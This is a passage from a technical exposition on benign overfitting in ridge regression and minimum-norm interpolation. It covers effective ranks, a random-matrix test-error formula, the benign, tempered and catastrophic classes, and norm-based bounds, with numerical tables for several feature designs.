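- σ² times k/n + n(μₖ₊₁² + μₖ₊₂² + …)/(λ + τₖ)².

The bounds depend on the penalty λ only through λ + τₖ, as in the exact calculation with junk features, but they apply to a general covariance matrix. They require the eigenvalues of the tail matrix, after adding λ to each, to be within a constant factor of each other. A tail with a large effective rank meets this condition without a penalty, while other tails need a large enough λ.

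Tsigler and Bartlett recommend a penalty of n times the largest tail variance, which in the non-benign design is 300/16, or about 19. With the cut after feature 3, this penalty increases λ + τ₃ from 0.28 to 19, which lowers the last part of the noise term from 28 to 0.006. The penalty also shrinks the signal coefficient more, and the formula gives about 0.009 for this shrinkage. A penalty can thus make up for the variance that the tail lacks, so tuned ridge does not need the condition on n/Rₖ.

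Tsigler and Bartlett also find that negative penalties, like those Kobak and colleagues observed, can help when the effective rank of the tail is far above n, there are few strong directions, and the signal is strong relative to the noise.

The upper bounds do not require the features to be mixtures of independent variables, so they also cover some regressions on nonlinear transformations of the inputs, such as polynomials. The matching lower bounds do require this independence. For the part of the error that comes from the signal, the lower bound applies to an average over random signs of the true coefficients, so the error for a particular coefficient vector could be below this bound.

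### Decay rates that qualify

Variances of 1/k² fall too fast for harmless interpolation, but slower decay also has a drawback. For variances k^(−α) with α > 1, the same calculation gives Rₖ ≈ k(2α − 1)/(α − 1)². The sum of the noise terms is smallest at a cut-off proportional to n, where it equals 2(α − 1)/√(2α − 1).

| Variance of feature k | Rₖ | Smallest k/n + n/Rₖ | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
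| k^(−2) | 3k | 1.15 | 1.6 |
| k^(−1.5) | 8k | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| k^(−1.1) | 120k | 0.18 | 10.6 |
| k^(−1.01) | 10,200k | 0.02 | 100.6 |

None of these lists is benign, because the noise terms do not shrink as n grows. With α = 1.01, the remaining error from noise would be hard to notice, but the drawback is a large total variance. At α = 1 the total variance and the implicit penalty both become infinite, so the interpolator loses the signal.

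A fixed, infinite list of variances leaves only a narrow gap between these two failures. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances of the form 1/(k^α log^β(k + 1)) and prove that they are benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. The logarithm makes the sum finite, and the decay is still slow enough for rₖ to grow like k log k, which is faster than k. The best cut-off is then of order n/log n, and both noise terms fall like 1/log n, so slowly that going from 300 observations to a million would reduce them by only about 60 percent.

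The gap is wider if the list of variances can change with the sample size n. If the kth variance is k^(−(1+a)), where a depends on n, interpolation is benign when a goes to zero more slowly than 1/n. The excess error is of order a + 1/(an). The first term is the error from fitting noise, and the second is the error from shrinkage, which is caused by the total variance of about 1/a. The sum is smallest when a = 1/√n, which is about 0.058 for 300 observations.

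With a finite number of features, the total variance is finite no matter how slowly the variances fall, which removes most of the difficulty. Bartlett and colleagues show that when the kth of p features has variance k^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, overfitting is benign whenever p grows faster than n but more slowly than n^(1/(1−α)). For variances of 1/√k, p can be any number much larger than n and much smaller than n². With too few features, the noise is spread over too few of them, and with too many, the total variance, about 2√p, becomes comparable to n.

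The other finite example is closer to the junk design. It starts with variances that fall exponentially, which are worse than 1/k², and adds the same small variance ε to each of p features. Interpolation is then benign if p grows faster than n and the total added variance εp is small compared with n, but not exponentially small in n. If εp were exponentially small, the number of original directions that stand out above the added variance would be proportional to n, making the strong part too large.

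The same repair works for the non-benign design. Adding 0.0025, the variance of one junk feature, to the variance of every feature raises the effective rank R₃ (with the cut after feature 3) from 11 to about 2,190 and lowers n/R₃ from 28 to 0.14. The decaying features all remain, slightly stronger than before, so they were not harmful in themselves. The original design did not have enough weak directions of similar size to absorb the noise.

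Bartlett and colleagues regard constant or slowly decaying variances in a large, growing but finite number of dimensions as the typical case of benign overfitting, because in infinite dimensions the variances must decay at a very specific rate. The tail variances have to be nearly equal if p is only a few times n, but they can be quite uneven if p is much larger, because Rₖ can then far exceed n even when it is a small fraction of the number of tail features.

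### What any exact fit has to pay

The lower bound that Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro calculated for Gaussian features is a case of a more general bound on the excess test error of any interpolator, which Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues derived in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019). If w fits every label exactly, then X(w − w*) equals the vector of noise in the training labels. When the features are transformed to be uncorrelated with variance 1, the excess test error is the squared length of the error vector w − w* in the new coordinates, and this vector must still reproduce the n noise values. The shortest vector that does so is the minimum-norm fit to pure noise, so no interpolator can have an excess error smaller than that vector's squared length.

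This argument works for any distribution of the features. For Gaussian features, the squared length is about σ²n/d when d is much larger than n. Muthukumar and colleagues obtain the same order for other light-tailed features. For feature vectors that are merely bounded in length, such as sines and cosines evaluated at random points, the lower bound they prove is smaller by a factor of log n.

The term n/Rₖ is the minimum-norm version of this error, with the number of features replaced by the effective number in the tail. In the junk design the two numbers are nearly equal, so the minimum-norm interpolator does nearly as well as any exact fit could. In the non-benign design, much better exact fits exist. Finding the best one requires knowing w*, but Muthukumar and colleagues construct a two-step interpolator for sparse signals that recovers the signal, fits the noise harmlessly and comes within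 a constant factor of the floor. Choosing the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients is not enough, because it tends to use few features, which suits a sparse signal but concentrates the noise.

### Signal in the weak directions

Spreading label noise over many features is harmless, but the interpolator spreads the signal in the same way. Muthukumar and colleagues show this with Fourier features, which are waves of increasing frequency, measured at n evenly spaced training points. At those points, a wave of frequency j has the same values as its aliases, the waves of frequency j + n, j + 2n and so on. With d features in total, each wave belongs to a group of d/n aliases.

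If all the features have the same variance, the minimum-norm interpolator splits each coefficient equally within its group. This reduces the error from noise, because splitting a coefficient into d/n equal parts divides its total squared length by d/n. The error from noise therefore falls from σ² at d = n to σ²n/d. But the splitting also shrinks a true coefficient to n/d of its size, and the rest "bleeds" into its aliases. These aliases agree with the signal at the training points and differ from it elsewhere, so the misplaced part adds further error.

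Unequal variances can prevent the bleeding. If the true feature has variance μ, the share of its coefficient that survives is

μ / (μ + combined variance of its aliases).

With ten times as many features as observations, each wave has nine aliases. If the wave and its aliases all have equal variance, the fit keeps a tenth of the true coefficient. If the true feature has variance 1 and each alias has variance 0.0025, the fit keeps 97.8 percent. Random features have no exact aliases, but the result is similar. At n = 300, with the variances of the junk design, the fit keeps about 98 percent of a strong coefficient.

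In the isotropic model, adding features drives the test error to the null error because of bleeding. Muthukumar and colleagues give a contrasting example in which the label is a constant plus noise, and every feature is 1 plus a small independent fluctuation. All the features share one strong direction that represents the constant, and the test error falls as more features are added.

The same dependence appears in the bounds of Tsigler and Bartlett. Up to constant factors, all the signal variance in the tail becomes error, however large the effective rank is. In the strong part, the loss decreases as the variance of the direction rises and the total variance of the tail falls. For the junk design as simulated, with all the signal on feature 1, their formula gives a signal term of 0.0014. The value of ‖w*‖²τ₃/n is much larger, at 0.056, because it has to allow for coefficient vectors of the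 same length in less favourable directions.

Suppose the signal in the junk design moves from feature 1 to one of the junk features and keeps its variance of 2.25. The spectrum does not change, so k/n and n/R₃ are still 0.01 and 0.10. But a feature with a standard deviation of 0.05 needs a coefficient of 30 to carry that much signal. This raises ‖w*‖² from 2.25 to 900 and ‖w*‖²τ₃/n from 0.056 to 22. The fitted coefficient would be only about a tenth of the true one, and an approximate random-matrix calculation gives a test error of 2.6, barely below the null error of 2.75. Spreading the signal over all the junk features leads to the same result.

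If the coefficient on the junk feature were 1.5 instead of 30, the feature would add only 0.006 to the label's variance, so losing it would hardly matter. Weak directions are therefore a problem only when their coefficients are large enough to make them important for prediction. An analyst can estimate the covariance spectrum from the features alone, but needs the labels to find out which directions carry the signal.

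## Numerical prediction: what interpolation costs in each design

The effective-rank theorems distinguish the junk design from the non-benign one, but their constants are too loose to give the test error at 300 observations. A formula from random matrix theory predicts the average test error of the minimum-norm interpolator and of ridge regression at any penalty. Its inputs are the covariance spectrum, the true coefficients, the noise variance and the sample size.

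### The formula

As before, μᵢ is the variance along principal direction i and wᵢ* the true coefficient in that direction. The first step is to find the number κ (kappa) that solves

μ₁/(μ₁ + κ) + μ₂/(μ₂ + κ) + … = n.

As κ rises from zero, the left side falls steadily from d to zero, so there is exactly one solution when d > n. Write Lᵢ for μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ). This is the share of the true coefficient that the fit keeps on average in direction i. It is close to 1 where the variance is far above κ and close to 0 where it is far below. The second step is

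test error = (σ² + B) / (1 − (L₁² + L₂² + …)/n),

where B, the shrinkage bias, is the sum of (1 − Lᵢ)²μᵢwᵢ*² over all directions.

For ridge regression with penalty λ, the first equation gains a term λ/κ on the left, and the second stays the same. Multiplying the first equation by κ shows what κ means:

nκ = λ + μ₁κ/(μ₁ + κ) + μ₂κ/(μ₂ + κ) + ….

So nκ is the total penalty, explicit plus implicit. A direction much weaker than κ adds its whole variance to the penalty, while a strong direction adds at most κ. With infinitely many infinitely weak junk features, the junk adds exactly τ, as in the exact calculation.

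The denominator comes from a feedback. Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, show that the formula describes a simpler problem in which the analyst estimates each coefficient separately, from one noisy measurement. The noise variance in those measurements is not σ²/n but the test error divided by n, because the errors in all the other coefficients act as additional noise. Direction i then costs Lᵢ² × (test error)/n, and therefore

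test error = σ² + B + (test error) × (L₁² + L₂² + …)/n.

Solving for the test error gives the formula. The rough calculation behind the effective-rank bounds used σ² instead of the test error on the right-hand side, which is accurate only when the excess error is small.

### Assumptions and proofs

Hastie and colleagues proved the formula for features that are linear mixtures of independent variables, with d and n of similar size. For the interpolator, they bound the approximation error additively, so the bound can be larger than the excess error itself when overfitting is nearly harmless. Cheng and Montanari instead bound the relative error and allow d to be much larger than n, or even infinite. Their result requires light-tailed features, a finite total variance and a finite sum of wᵢ*²/μᵢ. They suspect the last condition is an artefact of the proof.

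Their conditions also limit how long and flat the tail can be. In the version that Montanari presents, a rank similar to rₖ must stay below about n^(4/3), which rules out n² junk features. The exact calculation covers the opposite extreme, where the number of junk features goes to infinity first. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) cites several other proofs with explicit error bounds, including one by Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024) for kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on a possibly infinite list of nonlinear features.

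The theory guarantees little about the approximation's accuracy at n = 300. When d and n are of similar size, Cheng and Montanari's bound on the interpolator's relative error is of order n^(−1/14) for the noise part and n^(−1/28) for the signal part, which at n = 300 are 0.67 and 0.82 before any constants. They do not believe the exponents are tight, and in their simulations the formula was accurate well beyond what they could prove. For the isotropic design, Hellkvist and colleagues' exact formula gives 3.88, and the approximation gives 3.82.

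### The three designs

The following figures are for the basic version of the three designs of Zhou and colleagues.

| | Isotropic | Junk | Non-benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.167 | 0.0227 | 0.000025 |
| Implicit penalty nκ | 50 | 6.8 | 0.0075 |
| Share of the signal coefficient kept | 86% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| Shrinkage bias B | 0.046 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Sum of squared shares Lᵢ² | 257 | 32 | 156 |
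| Multiplier 1/(1 − sum/n) | 7.0 | 1.12 | 2.09 |

Multiplying σ² + B by the last row gives the interpolator's test error. For tuned ridge, the test error is the minimum of the formula over a range of penalties.

| | Bayes error | Tuned ridge | Interpolator | Null error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.50 | 1.48 | 3.82 | 2.75 |
| Junk | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 2.75 |
| Non-benign | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.04 | 2.75 |

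Tuned ridge does about equally well in the junk and non-benign designs, and slightly better in the non-benign one. Prediction error in the two designs differs much only when the model interpolates, so someone who always tunes the penalty would have no reason to call the 1/k² features harmful.

The best explicit penalty is about 12 in the junk design and about 8 in the non-benign design. The junk features already supply an implicit penalty of 6.8, so an analyst who leaves out the explicit penalty loses little. In the non-benign design, the implicit penalty is about a thousand times too small. The tail's total variance is 0.28, but most of it comes from features far stronger than κ, and these add almost nothing to the penalty. The exact explicit penalty matters little in this design, as long as there is one. The value of about 19 that Tsigler and Bartlett recommend gives a test error of 0.514.

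κ also shows which features cause most of the damage. In the non-benign design, it equals 1/200², the variance of feature 200, so the interpolator uses only 300 noisy observations to fit roughly the first 200 coefficients with little shrinkage. These features account for over 80 percent of the sum of squared shares.

Even tuned ridge predicts poorly in the isotropic design, with an error of 1.48, because its penalty cannot shrink the 349 irrelevant coefficients without also shrinking the relevant one. Interpolation makes the error much larger.

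### More features

The next table varies the number of features at n = 300. In the junk design, the combined variance of the junk features stays at 7.49, so each one has less variance as their number grows. In the non-benign design, the added features continue the sequence of variances 1/k².

| Total features | Junk | Non-benign |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| 3,000 | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 1.01 |
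| 100,000 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Limit | 0.506 | 0.998 |

The junk design's error stays slightly above 0.50. Estimating three strong coefficients from 300 observations adds about 0.005, and the implicit penalty adds about 0.001 by shrinking the signal. Both amounts go to zero as n grows with the junk variance fixed.

In the non-benign design, adding features beyond the first 3,000 hardly reduces the error. Feature 3,000 has a variance of about one ten-millionth, and all the features after it together add only 0.0003 to the total variance. The error settles at about twice the Bayes error.

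### Where the factor of two comes from

The factor of two is a special case. For an infinite list of variances k^(−α), with α > 1, the multiplier tends to α as n grows. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) derived this rule in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* by evaluating two integrals. They remarked that the complicated terms cancel so neatly that a simpler derivation probably exists, and integration by parts provides one.

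Since the shares Lᵢ add up to n, the denominator of the formula can also take the form

1 − (L₁² + L₂² + …)/n = (L₁(1 − L₁) + L₂(1 − L₂) + …)/n.

For variances k^(−α), the share of feature k is L(k) = 1/(1 + κk^α). When n is large, κ is small and L changes slowly with k, so integrals from zero to infinity can replace the sums. Integrating by parts,

∫ L(k) dk = −∫ k L′(k) dk = α ∫ L(k)(1 − L(k)) dk.

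The boundary term kL(k) vanishes at both ends because α > 1, and differentiating L gives the second equality. The left side equals n, so the integral of L(1 − L) is n/α. The denominator is therefore 1/α, and the multiplier is α. The shrinkage bias disappears as κ goes to zero, which leaves a test error of ασ². In Mallinar and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 Gaussian features, the test error at about 1,000 observations was close to this value for a range of exponents.

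The excess error from noise is thus (α − 1)σ², which is σ² for α = 2 and 0.1σ² for α = 1.1. The corresponding sums k/n + n/Rₖ from the effective-rank theorems were 1.15 and 0.18, so they had the right order of magnitude even without the theorems' constants.

An exponent close to 1 is therefore almost harmless in the limit, but convergence can be slow. The table uses infinitely many features with variances k^(−α) and the same signal, noise and sample size as before.

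| Variance of feature k | Interpolator, n = 300 | Tuned ridge, n = 300 | Interpolator, limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| k^(−2) | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| k^(−1.5) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| k^(−1.1) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| k^(−1.01) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.505 |

With α = 1.01, the weak features have so much combined variance that the implicit penalty shrinks the signal coefficient by a quarter at n = 300. Adding a positive penalty doesn't help, because the fit already shrinks the coefficient too much. At n = 3,000, the same implicit penalty matters far less, and the predicted error is 0.507.

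### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues introduced the term "tempered" for interpolators that are neither consistent nor useless, such as one whose error settles at twice the Bayes error. They classify interpolators by the limit of the test error as the sample grows, when the labels are noisy.

| Class | Limit of the test error | Example of feature variances | Limit of the multiplier |
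|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Bayes error | 1/(k log²(k + 1)) | 1 |
| Tempered | finite, above the Bayes error | k^(−α) with α > 1 | α |
| Catastrophic | infinite | e^(−k) | infinite |

The catastrophic case follows from the second form of the denominator. The product L(1 − L) is sizeable only for features whose variance is within a small factor of κ. When variances fall exponentially, only a few features are that close to κ at any sample size. For variances of e^(−k), the products add up to about 1, so the denominator is about 1/n and the multiplier is about n. With 300 observations and a noise variance of 0.5, the formula gives a test error of about 150, more than fifty times the null error. This figure is only a rough indication of scale, because Cheng and Montanari's theorem does not cover a denominator so close to zero.

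Under a power law, by contrast, the number of features with variances near κ grows in proportion to n. Spreading the noise over these features keeps the error finite, but the error does not fall to the Bayes error.

Mallinar and colleagues studied kernel regression. The Laplace kernel on m-dimensional inputs corresponds to an exponent of 1 + 1/m, so interpolation with it is tempered, with an excess error of about σ²/m. The Gaussian kernel's variances fall faster than any power, and in their simulations its error without a penalty eventually rose with the sample size. They were interested in tempered overfitting because of neural networks. When they trained image classifiers to fit noisy labels exactly, the error levelled off above the best possible value, while the error of networks that stopped training early came close to it.

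### The cost of overfitting

An interpolator's test error can exceed the Bayes error because it overfits or because the features are unsuitable for the task even with the best penalty. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023) separate these causes in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* by dividing the interpolator's test error by that of tuned ridge. They call this ratio the cost of overfitting and prove that it never exceeds the multiplier, assuming the formula is exact.

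Raising λ raises κ, which lowers every share Lᵢ and so increases the shrinkage bias. Any ridge fit with a positive penalty therefore has at least as much bias as the interpolator. The denominator in the ridge fit's test error is at most 1, so that error is at least σ² + B, with B taken at λ = 0. The interpolator's test error is the multiplier times σ² + B, so it is at most the multiplier times the test error of any ridge fit.

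| | Cost of overfitting | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| Junk | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Non-benign | 2.05 | 2.09 |

The multiplier depends only on the spectrum and the sample size, so an analyst can bound the factor by which interpolation raises error over tuned ridge without knowing anything about the true coefficients. The bound is exact when the features carry no signal, and nearly exact when tuned ridge comes close to the Bayes error, as in the last two designs. It is loose in the isotropic design because tuned ridge is far from the Bayes error there.

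The ratio can be close to 1 even when the model predicts poorly. With isotropic features and d = 100n, the multiplier is 1.01, so interpolation raises the test error by at most one percent over tuned ridge. The test error is still 2.73, almost the null error, because the signal has spread into the irrelevant features. Mallinar and colleagues' definition counts this as a failure of interpolation, while Zhou and colleagues count it as a hard problem on which tuned ridge fails too.

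Their paper also connects the formula to the effective ranks with explicit constants. For any cut-off k < n with Rₖ > n,

multiplier ≤ 1 / ((1 − k/n)²(1 − n/Rₖ)).

For the junk design with the cut after feature 3, this gives a bound of 1.13, against an actual value of 1.12. This is a usable guarantee at 300 observations, which the earlier theorems could not provide, but it is only as reliable as the formula. For the non-benign design, the best cut-off gives a bound of about 15, against an actual value of 2.09. We can therefore use the bound to confirm that a spectrum is safe, but not to estimate accurately how harmful an unsafe one is.

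Zhou and colleagues also settle which class each fixed, infinite list of variances belongs to, a question Mallinar and colleagues had left open. Overfitting is benign if the limit of k/rₖ as k grows is zero, tempered if it is positive and finite, and catastrophic if it is infinite. For power laws, k/rₖ tends to α − 1, which is also the excess error in units of σ².

### Errors in the covariance

All these predictions assume that the covariance matrix is known. In practice an analyst estimates it from data, and it can shift between populations. Imanov and colleagues ask how much such a change can alter the noise part of the prediction. They use v, the sum of squared shares divided by n, which makes the multiplier 1/(1 − v). The junk design has v = 0.11, and the non-benign design has v = 0.52.

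They show that a change of rank k, such as adding, removing or rescaling k directions, moves v by at most 3k/n, however large the change is. If ten of the junk features had a variance of one million instead of 0.0025, the formula would give a test error of 0.58 instead of 0.56. The increase is small because a feature with variance far above κ adds about σ²/n of estimation error, the same as estimating one coefficient, and increasing its variance further adds nothing.

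The same reasoning applies to the non-benign design. Features 4 to 19 are stronger than a junk feature, but deleting all sixteen lowers the predicted error only from 1.04 to 0.99.

Small errors in all the variances at once are also tolerable. If each variance is off by a factor of at most 1.1, v changes by a factor of at most 1.1⁴, or about 1.46. In the junk design, the excess error from noise would rise from 0.06 to at most 0.09.

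Benign overfitting becomes harmful when a number of directions comparable to n change, at variances near κ. Imanov and colleagues construct an example with one feature of variance 1 and n² junk features of variance 1/n². As n grows, the excess error from noise goes to zero. If n of the junk features have their variance raised to 1/n, the excess error from noise instead converges to 0.17σ², even though these are a vanishing fraction of all the features and no variance changes by as much as 1/n. The change is small by the standard measures of distance between matrices because they compare it with the largest variance or average it over all n² features, whereas the relevant comparison is with the number of observations.

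The junk design reacts in the same way. Raising the variance of 300 of its 2,997 junk features from 0.0025 to 0.025 increases the predicted error from 0.56 to 0.64. Raising it to 1 increases the error to 2.14, because the regression then has 303 strong coefficients to estimate from 300 observations. Conversely, adding 0.0025 to every variance in the non-benign design, a repair based on the effective ranks, reduces its error from 1.04 to 0.57.

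Imanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 3,000 random nonlinear features of 1,797 digit images, with 300 training observations. The formula predicted v = 0.53, and simulation gave 0.56. As predicted, the simulated value didn't change when they multiplied the variances of the five strongest directions by 1,000, but it rose to 0.73 when they did the same to 300 directions below κ.

The formula failed in one case, when Imanov and colleagues multiplied the twenty strongest directions by 1,000. The predicted value stayed at 0.53, but the simulated value rose to 0.78. The variances near κ had barely changed, so nobody could have predicted the increase from the spectrum alone. They attribute it to dependence between the strong and weak directions of real data, which is absent in uncorrelated Gaussian features.

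## Norm-based bounds: why the test-error curve goes flat

All the results so far start from a formula for the fitted coefficients, so they cover ridge regression and its limit, the minimum-norm interpolator. In practice an analyst may get a predictor with no such formula by stopping gradient descent early, starting it away from zero or running into rounding errors. A second line of theory bounds the test error of every coefficient vector using only its training error and its length. It also gives a general reason why test error stays flat along part of the ridge path with junk features, which the exact calculation explained by a shifted penalty.

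Uniform convergence is the classical way to bound test error. The analyst picks a set of predictors that almost certainly contains the fitted one, such as all coefficient vectors up to a certain length, and bounds the gap between training and test error for every predictor in the set. An interpolator has zero training error, so its test error is at most the largest gap in the set. Proving consistency this way requires showing that the largest gap converges to σ².

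### Why the usual bounds fail

In 2020 Zhou and colleagues proved that this approach fails in their junk setting, where the number of junk features goes to infinity for each n and τ/n then goes to zero. The interpolator's squared length is about nσ²/τ, and the ball of all vectors up to that length also contains predictors very different from the interpolator. The worst gap in the ball grows at least as fast as √(n/τ).

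Suppose there is one signal feature with coefficient 1.5, the noise variance is 0.5, n = 10,000 and τ = 100. The interpolator's squared length is then about 52. The ball also contains a predictor with a signal coefficient of −3.5, which is off by 5, and junk coefficients of squared length 25, chosen to cancel as much of the resulting training error as possible. Its test error is 25.5 and its training error is about 20.8, so the gap is more than nine times the Bayes error. More data makes the bound worse. With a million observations and the same τ, the ball contains a predictor whose signal coefficient is off by 50, and the gap is about 50.

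No sensible method would return such a predictor, so the ball may be too large. Zhou and colleagues therefore considered the smallest set that an argument of this kind could use, following Nagarajan and Kolter's work on classification. This set contains only the predictors that the method returns on a collection of typical training sets with a combined probability of more than one half. Even among these predictors, the largest absolute gap between training and test error is at least 3σ² in the limit.

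The proof reverses the sign of every junk feature in a training set. Gaussian features are symmetric, so the reversed data are exactly as likely as the original, and any collection of training sets with probability above one half must contain both members of some such pair. In the simplest case, there are no signal features and the labels are pure noise. The interpolator fitted to the reversed data predicts Y on that data, so it predicts −Y on the original data. Its error on each original label is twice the label's value, which gives a training error of 4σ². Its test error is still about σ² because the method is consistent.

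This predictor has an excellent test error and a bad training error, so its failure is not a concern. The theorem rules out bounds on the absolute gap, but a proof of consistency only needs to bound the test error minus the training error. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that existing proofs of uniform convergence essentially bound the absolute gap.

### Restricting the bound to exact fits

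The predictors that cause trouble in both arguments have large training errors. Zhou and colleagues exclude them by considering only predictors in the ball that fit the training data exactly. Learning theorists have long used this restriction for noiseless problems, and here it also works with noise. Among all interpolators whose norm is at most α times the minimum, the worst test error converges to α²σ².

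Two interpolators differ by a vector v with Xv = 0. This v can change the signal coefficients only if its junk part cancels the change on all n training observations, which requires the junk part to be about √(n/τ) times as long as the signal part. If v has squared length ℓ, it therefore adds at most about ℓτ/n to the test error. An interpolator α times as long as the shortest one has an extra squared length of (α² − 1)nσ²/τ, which adds at most (α² − 1)σ² to the test error.

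An interpolator that is 10 percent longer than necessary has a test error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. An interpolator that exceeds the minimum length by only a fixed amount is still consistent. This covers gradient descent that starts at a fixed distance from zero, because its end point is longer than the shortest interpolator by at most that distance. The predictor must both interpolate and be short, because some short predictors fit the data badly and a long enough interpolator can be arbitrarily bad.

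Koehler and colleagues extended the result from the junk setting to any covariance matrix, for Gaussian features. They also reconciled it with Bartlett and Long's (2020) theorem that no tight bound on the excess error can depend only on the fitted predictor and the sample size. That theorem covers only bounds that use neither the training error nor the noise level, so it does not apply to a bound that assumes zero training error.

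### A bound for every predictor

In *Optimistic Rates*, Zhou and colleagues dropped the restriction to exact fits. For Gaussian features and a cut-off after the k strongest directions, they proved that with high probability every coefficient vector w satisfies, approximately,

test error ≤ (√(training error) + ‖w‖√(τₖ/n))².

As before, τₖ is the total variance of the tail. The approximation leaves out a factor that tends to 1 as k/n goes to zero, and smaller terms that depend on the desired confidence.

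If an analyst fixed w before seeing any data, its training and test errors would be nearly equal. A w chosen afterwards can have a lower training error because it can fit chance patterns in the sample. The theorem shows that the square root of the training error can fall below the square root of the test error by at most ‖w‖√(τₖ/n). The proof uses Gordon's Gaussian minimax theorem, which replaces the n by d matrix of random features with two random vectors, one of length n and one of length d. The first vector reproduces the test error. The second determines how much w can align with the training data, which is at most ‖w‖ times the length of a typical feature vector.

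*Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the comparison involves square roots. Classical theory bounds the gap between test and training error for losses that change at a limited rate as the prediction changes. The squared error has no such limit, but its square root, the absolute error, never changes by more than the prediction does. The classical argument therefore carries over to the square roots.

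Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) had already proved a bound that tightens as the training error falls, in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, for a much wider class of distributions and losses. For squared error, however, their theorem multiplies the squared length term by as much as 200,000 log³ n, or about 37 million at n = 300. The factor is this large because their proof converts between different measures of complexity and back again, and each conversion loosens the bound.

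In classical problems, a large constant is tolerable because it multiplies a quantity that shrinks as the sample grows, but the length term of an interpolator does not shrink. With junk features, the squared length is about nσ²/τ, and multiplying it by τ/n gives σ². If the constant were 2 instead of 1, the bound would converge to 2σ², which would hold both for a consistent interpolator and for one whose test error is twice the Bayes error.

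Even with the right constant, the theorem's formal guarantee requires at least about 8,700 observations when there are three strong features. With fewer observations, the leading terms are an approximation whose accuracy has to be checked with simulations or the random-matrix formula.

A bound that uses only the length of w can also be too loose. For isotropic features, it is far above the true test error near the double-descent peak. Zhou and colleagues recover the exact limiting curve by treating the component of w along w* separately. They also show that a bound based only on training error is necessarily imprecise. When d/n is fixed below 1, some predictors have a training error within a small multiple of σ²/√n of the least-squares fit's training error, but their test error is higher by order σ²/n^(1/4).

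### From the bound to a flat curve

In the limit of many junk features, the two parts of the bound offset each other almost exactly. At an explicit penalty λ, the signal features leave a residual on each training observation. The junk coefficients fit a share τ/(λ + τ) of it, and the remaining share, λ/(λ + τ), is the training residual of the full model. Once the penalty is low enough for the model to fit the signal, the residuals that the signal features leave have a typical size of σ. Then

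√(training error) ≈ σλ/(λ + τ)

length of the junk coefficients × √(τ/n) ≈ στ/(λ + τ).

The sum is σ at every λ, because as λ falls, the norm of the coefficient vector grows by just enough to offset the drop in training error. The signal coefficients add at most about ‖w*‖√(τ/n), which is small when τ is small compared with n.

Zhou and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 600 observations and 20 features. One feature has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1, the junk features have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the noise variance is 0.5. Averaged over ten trials, the test error is roughly flat once the ridge solution is longer than w*. The bound stays close to the test error along the whole ridge path, even though the training error and the solution's length change greatly.

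The random-matrix formula gives approximate values for the same setting, where τ = 30, the Bayes error is 0.5 and the null error is 1.5.

| Penalty λ | Root of training error | Length of w | Length × √(τ/n) | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 1.83 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
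| 10 | 0.18 | 2.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.39 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The solution becomes longer than w* when the penalty falls to about 130. As the penalty decreases from there to zero, the solution's length more than triples and its training error drops to zero, but its test error stays between 0.51 and 0.55.

The general flatness theorem does not require the junk features to be identical. It covers the predictors that minimise the training error subject to a limit R on their length, which are the ridge solutions indexed by R. If the three conditions for consistency hold, the worst test error over all R ≥ ‖w*‖ converges to σ², so every predictor on the path from length ‖w*‖ to the interpolator is consistent.

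The proof mixes the true coefficients with the interpolator ŵ. Consider (1 − a)w* + aŵ for some a between 0 and 1. The interpolator has no residuals and w* has the noise as its residuals, so the mixture has a root training error of about (1 − a)σ. Its length is at most (1 − a)‖w*‖ + a‖ŵ‖. The ridge solution with that much length available fits the training data at least as well as the mixture does, so the bound for the mixture also covers the ridge solution. Koehler and colleagues showed that under the three conditions ‖ŵ‖ is at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/τₖ). Inserting this into the bound gives

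test error ≤ (σ + ‖w*‖√(τₖ/n))²,

and a has dropped out.

The estimate of ‖ŵ‖ is the step that fails for non-benign features. In the non-benign design with 300 observations, cutting after feature 3 gives an estimate of about 25, but the actual length from the formula is about 140. The few features with appreciable variance cannot fit all the noise, so the model has to put large coefficients on very weak ones. The squared length term is then 19, far above the null error of 2.75. The true test error is 1.04, so the bound is useless as an estimate here, but it correctly shows no flat stretch near the Bayes error. As with the effective ranks, a later cut does not help.

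### Why tuned ridge needs only two conditions

The same bound shows that ridge regression can succeed where interpolation fails. Choose the penalty at which the training error equals the average squared noise in the training labels. Of all the predictors that fit at least this well, the ridge solution is the shortest. The true vector w* is one of them, since its residuals are the noise itself, so the ridge solution is no longer than w*. Its root training error is about σ, and therefore

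test error ≤ (σ + ‖w*‖√(τₖ/n))².

This is the bound from the flatness theorem, but the argument does not use the interpolator or the effective rank of the tail. The argument requires k/n → 0 and ‖w*‖²τₖ/n → 0. The theorem's third condition, n/Rₖ → 0, is needed only to keep the interpolator's norm small.

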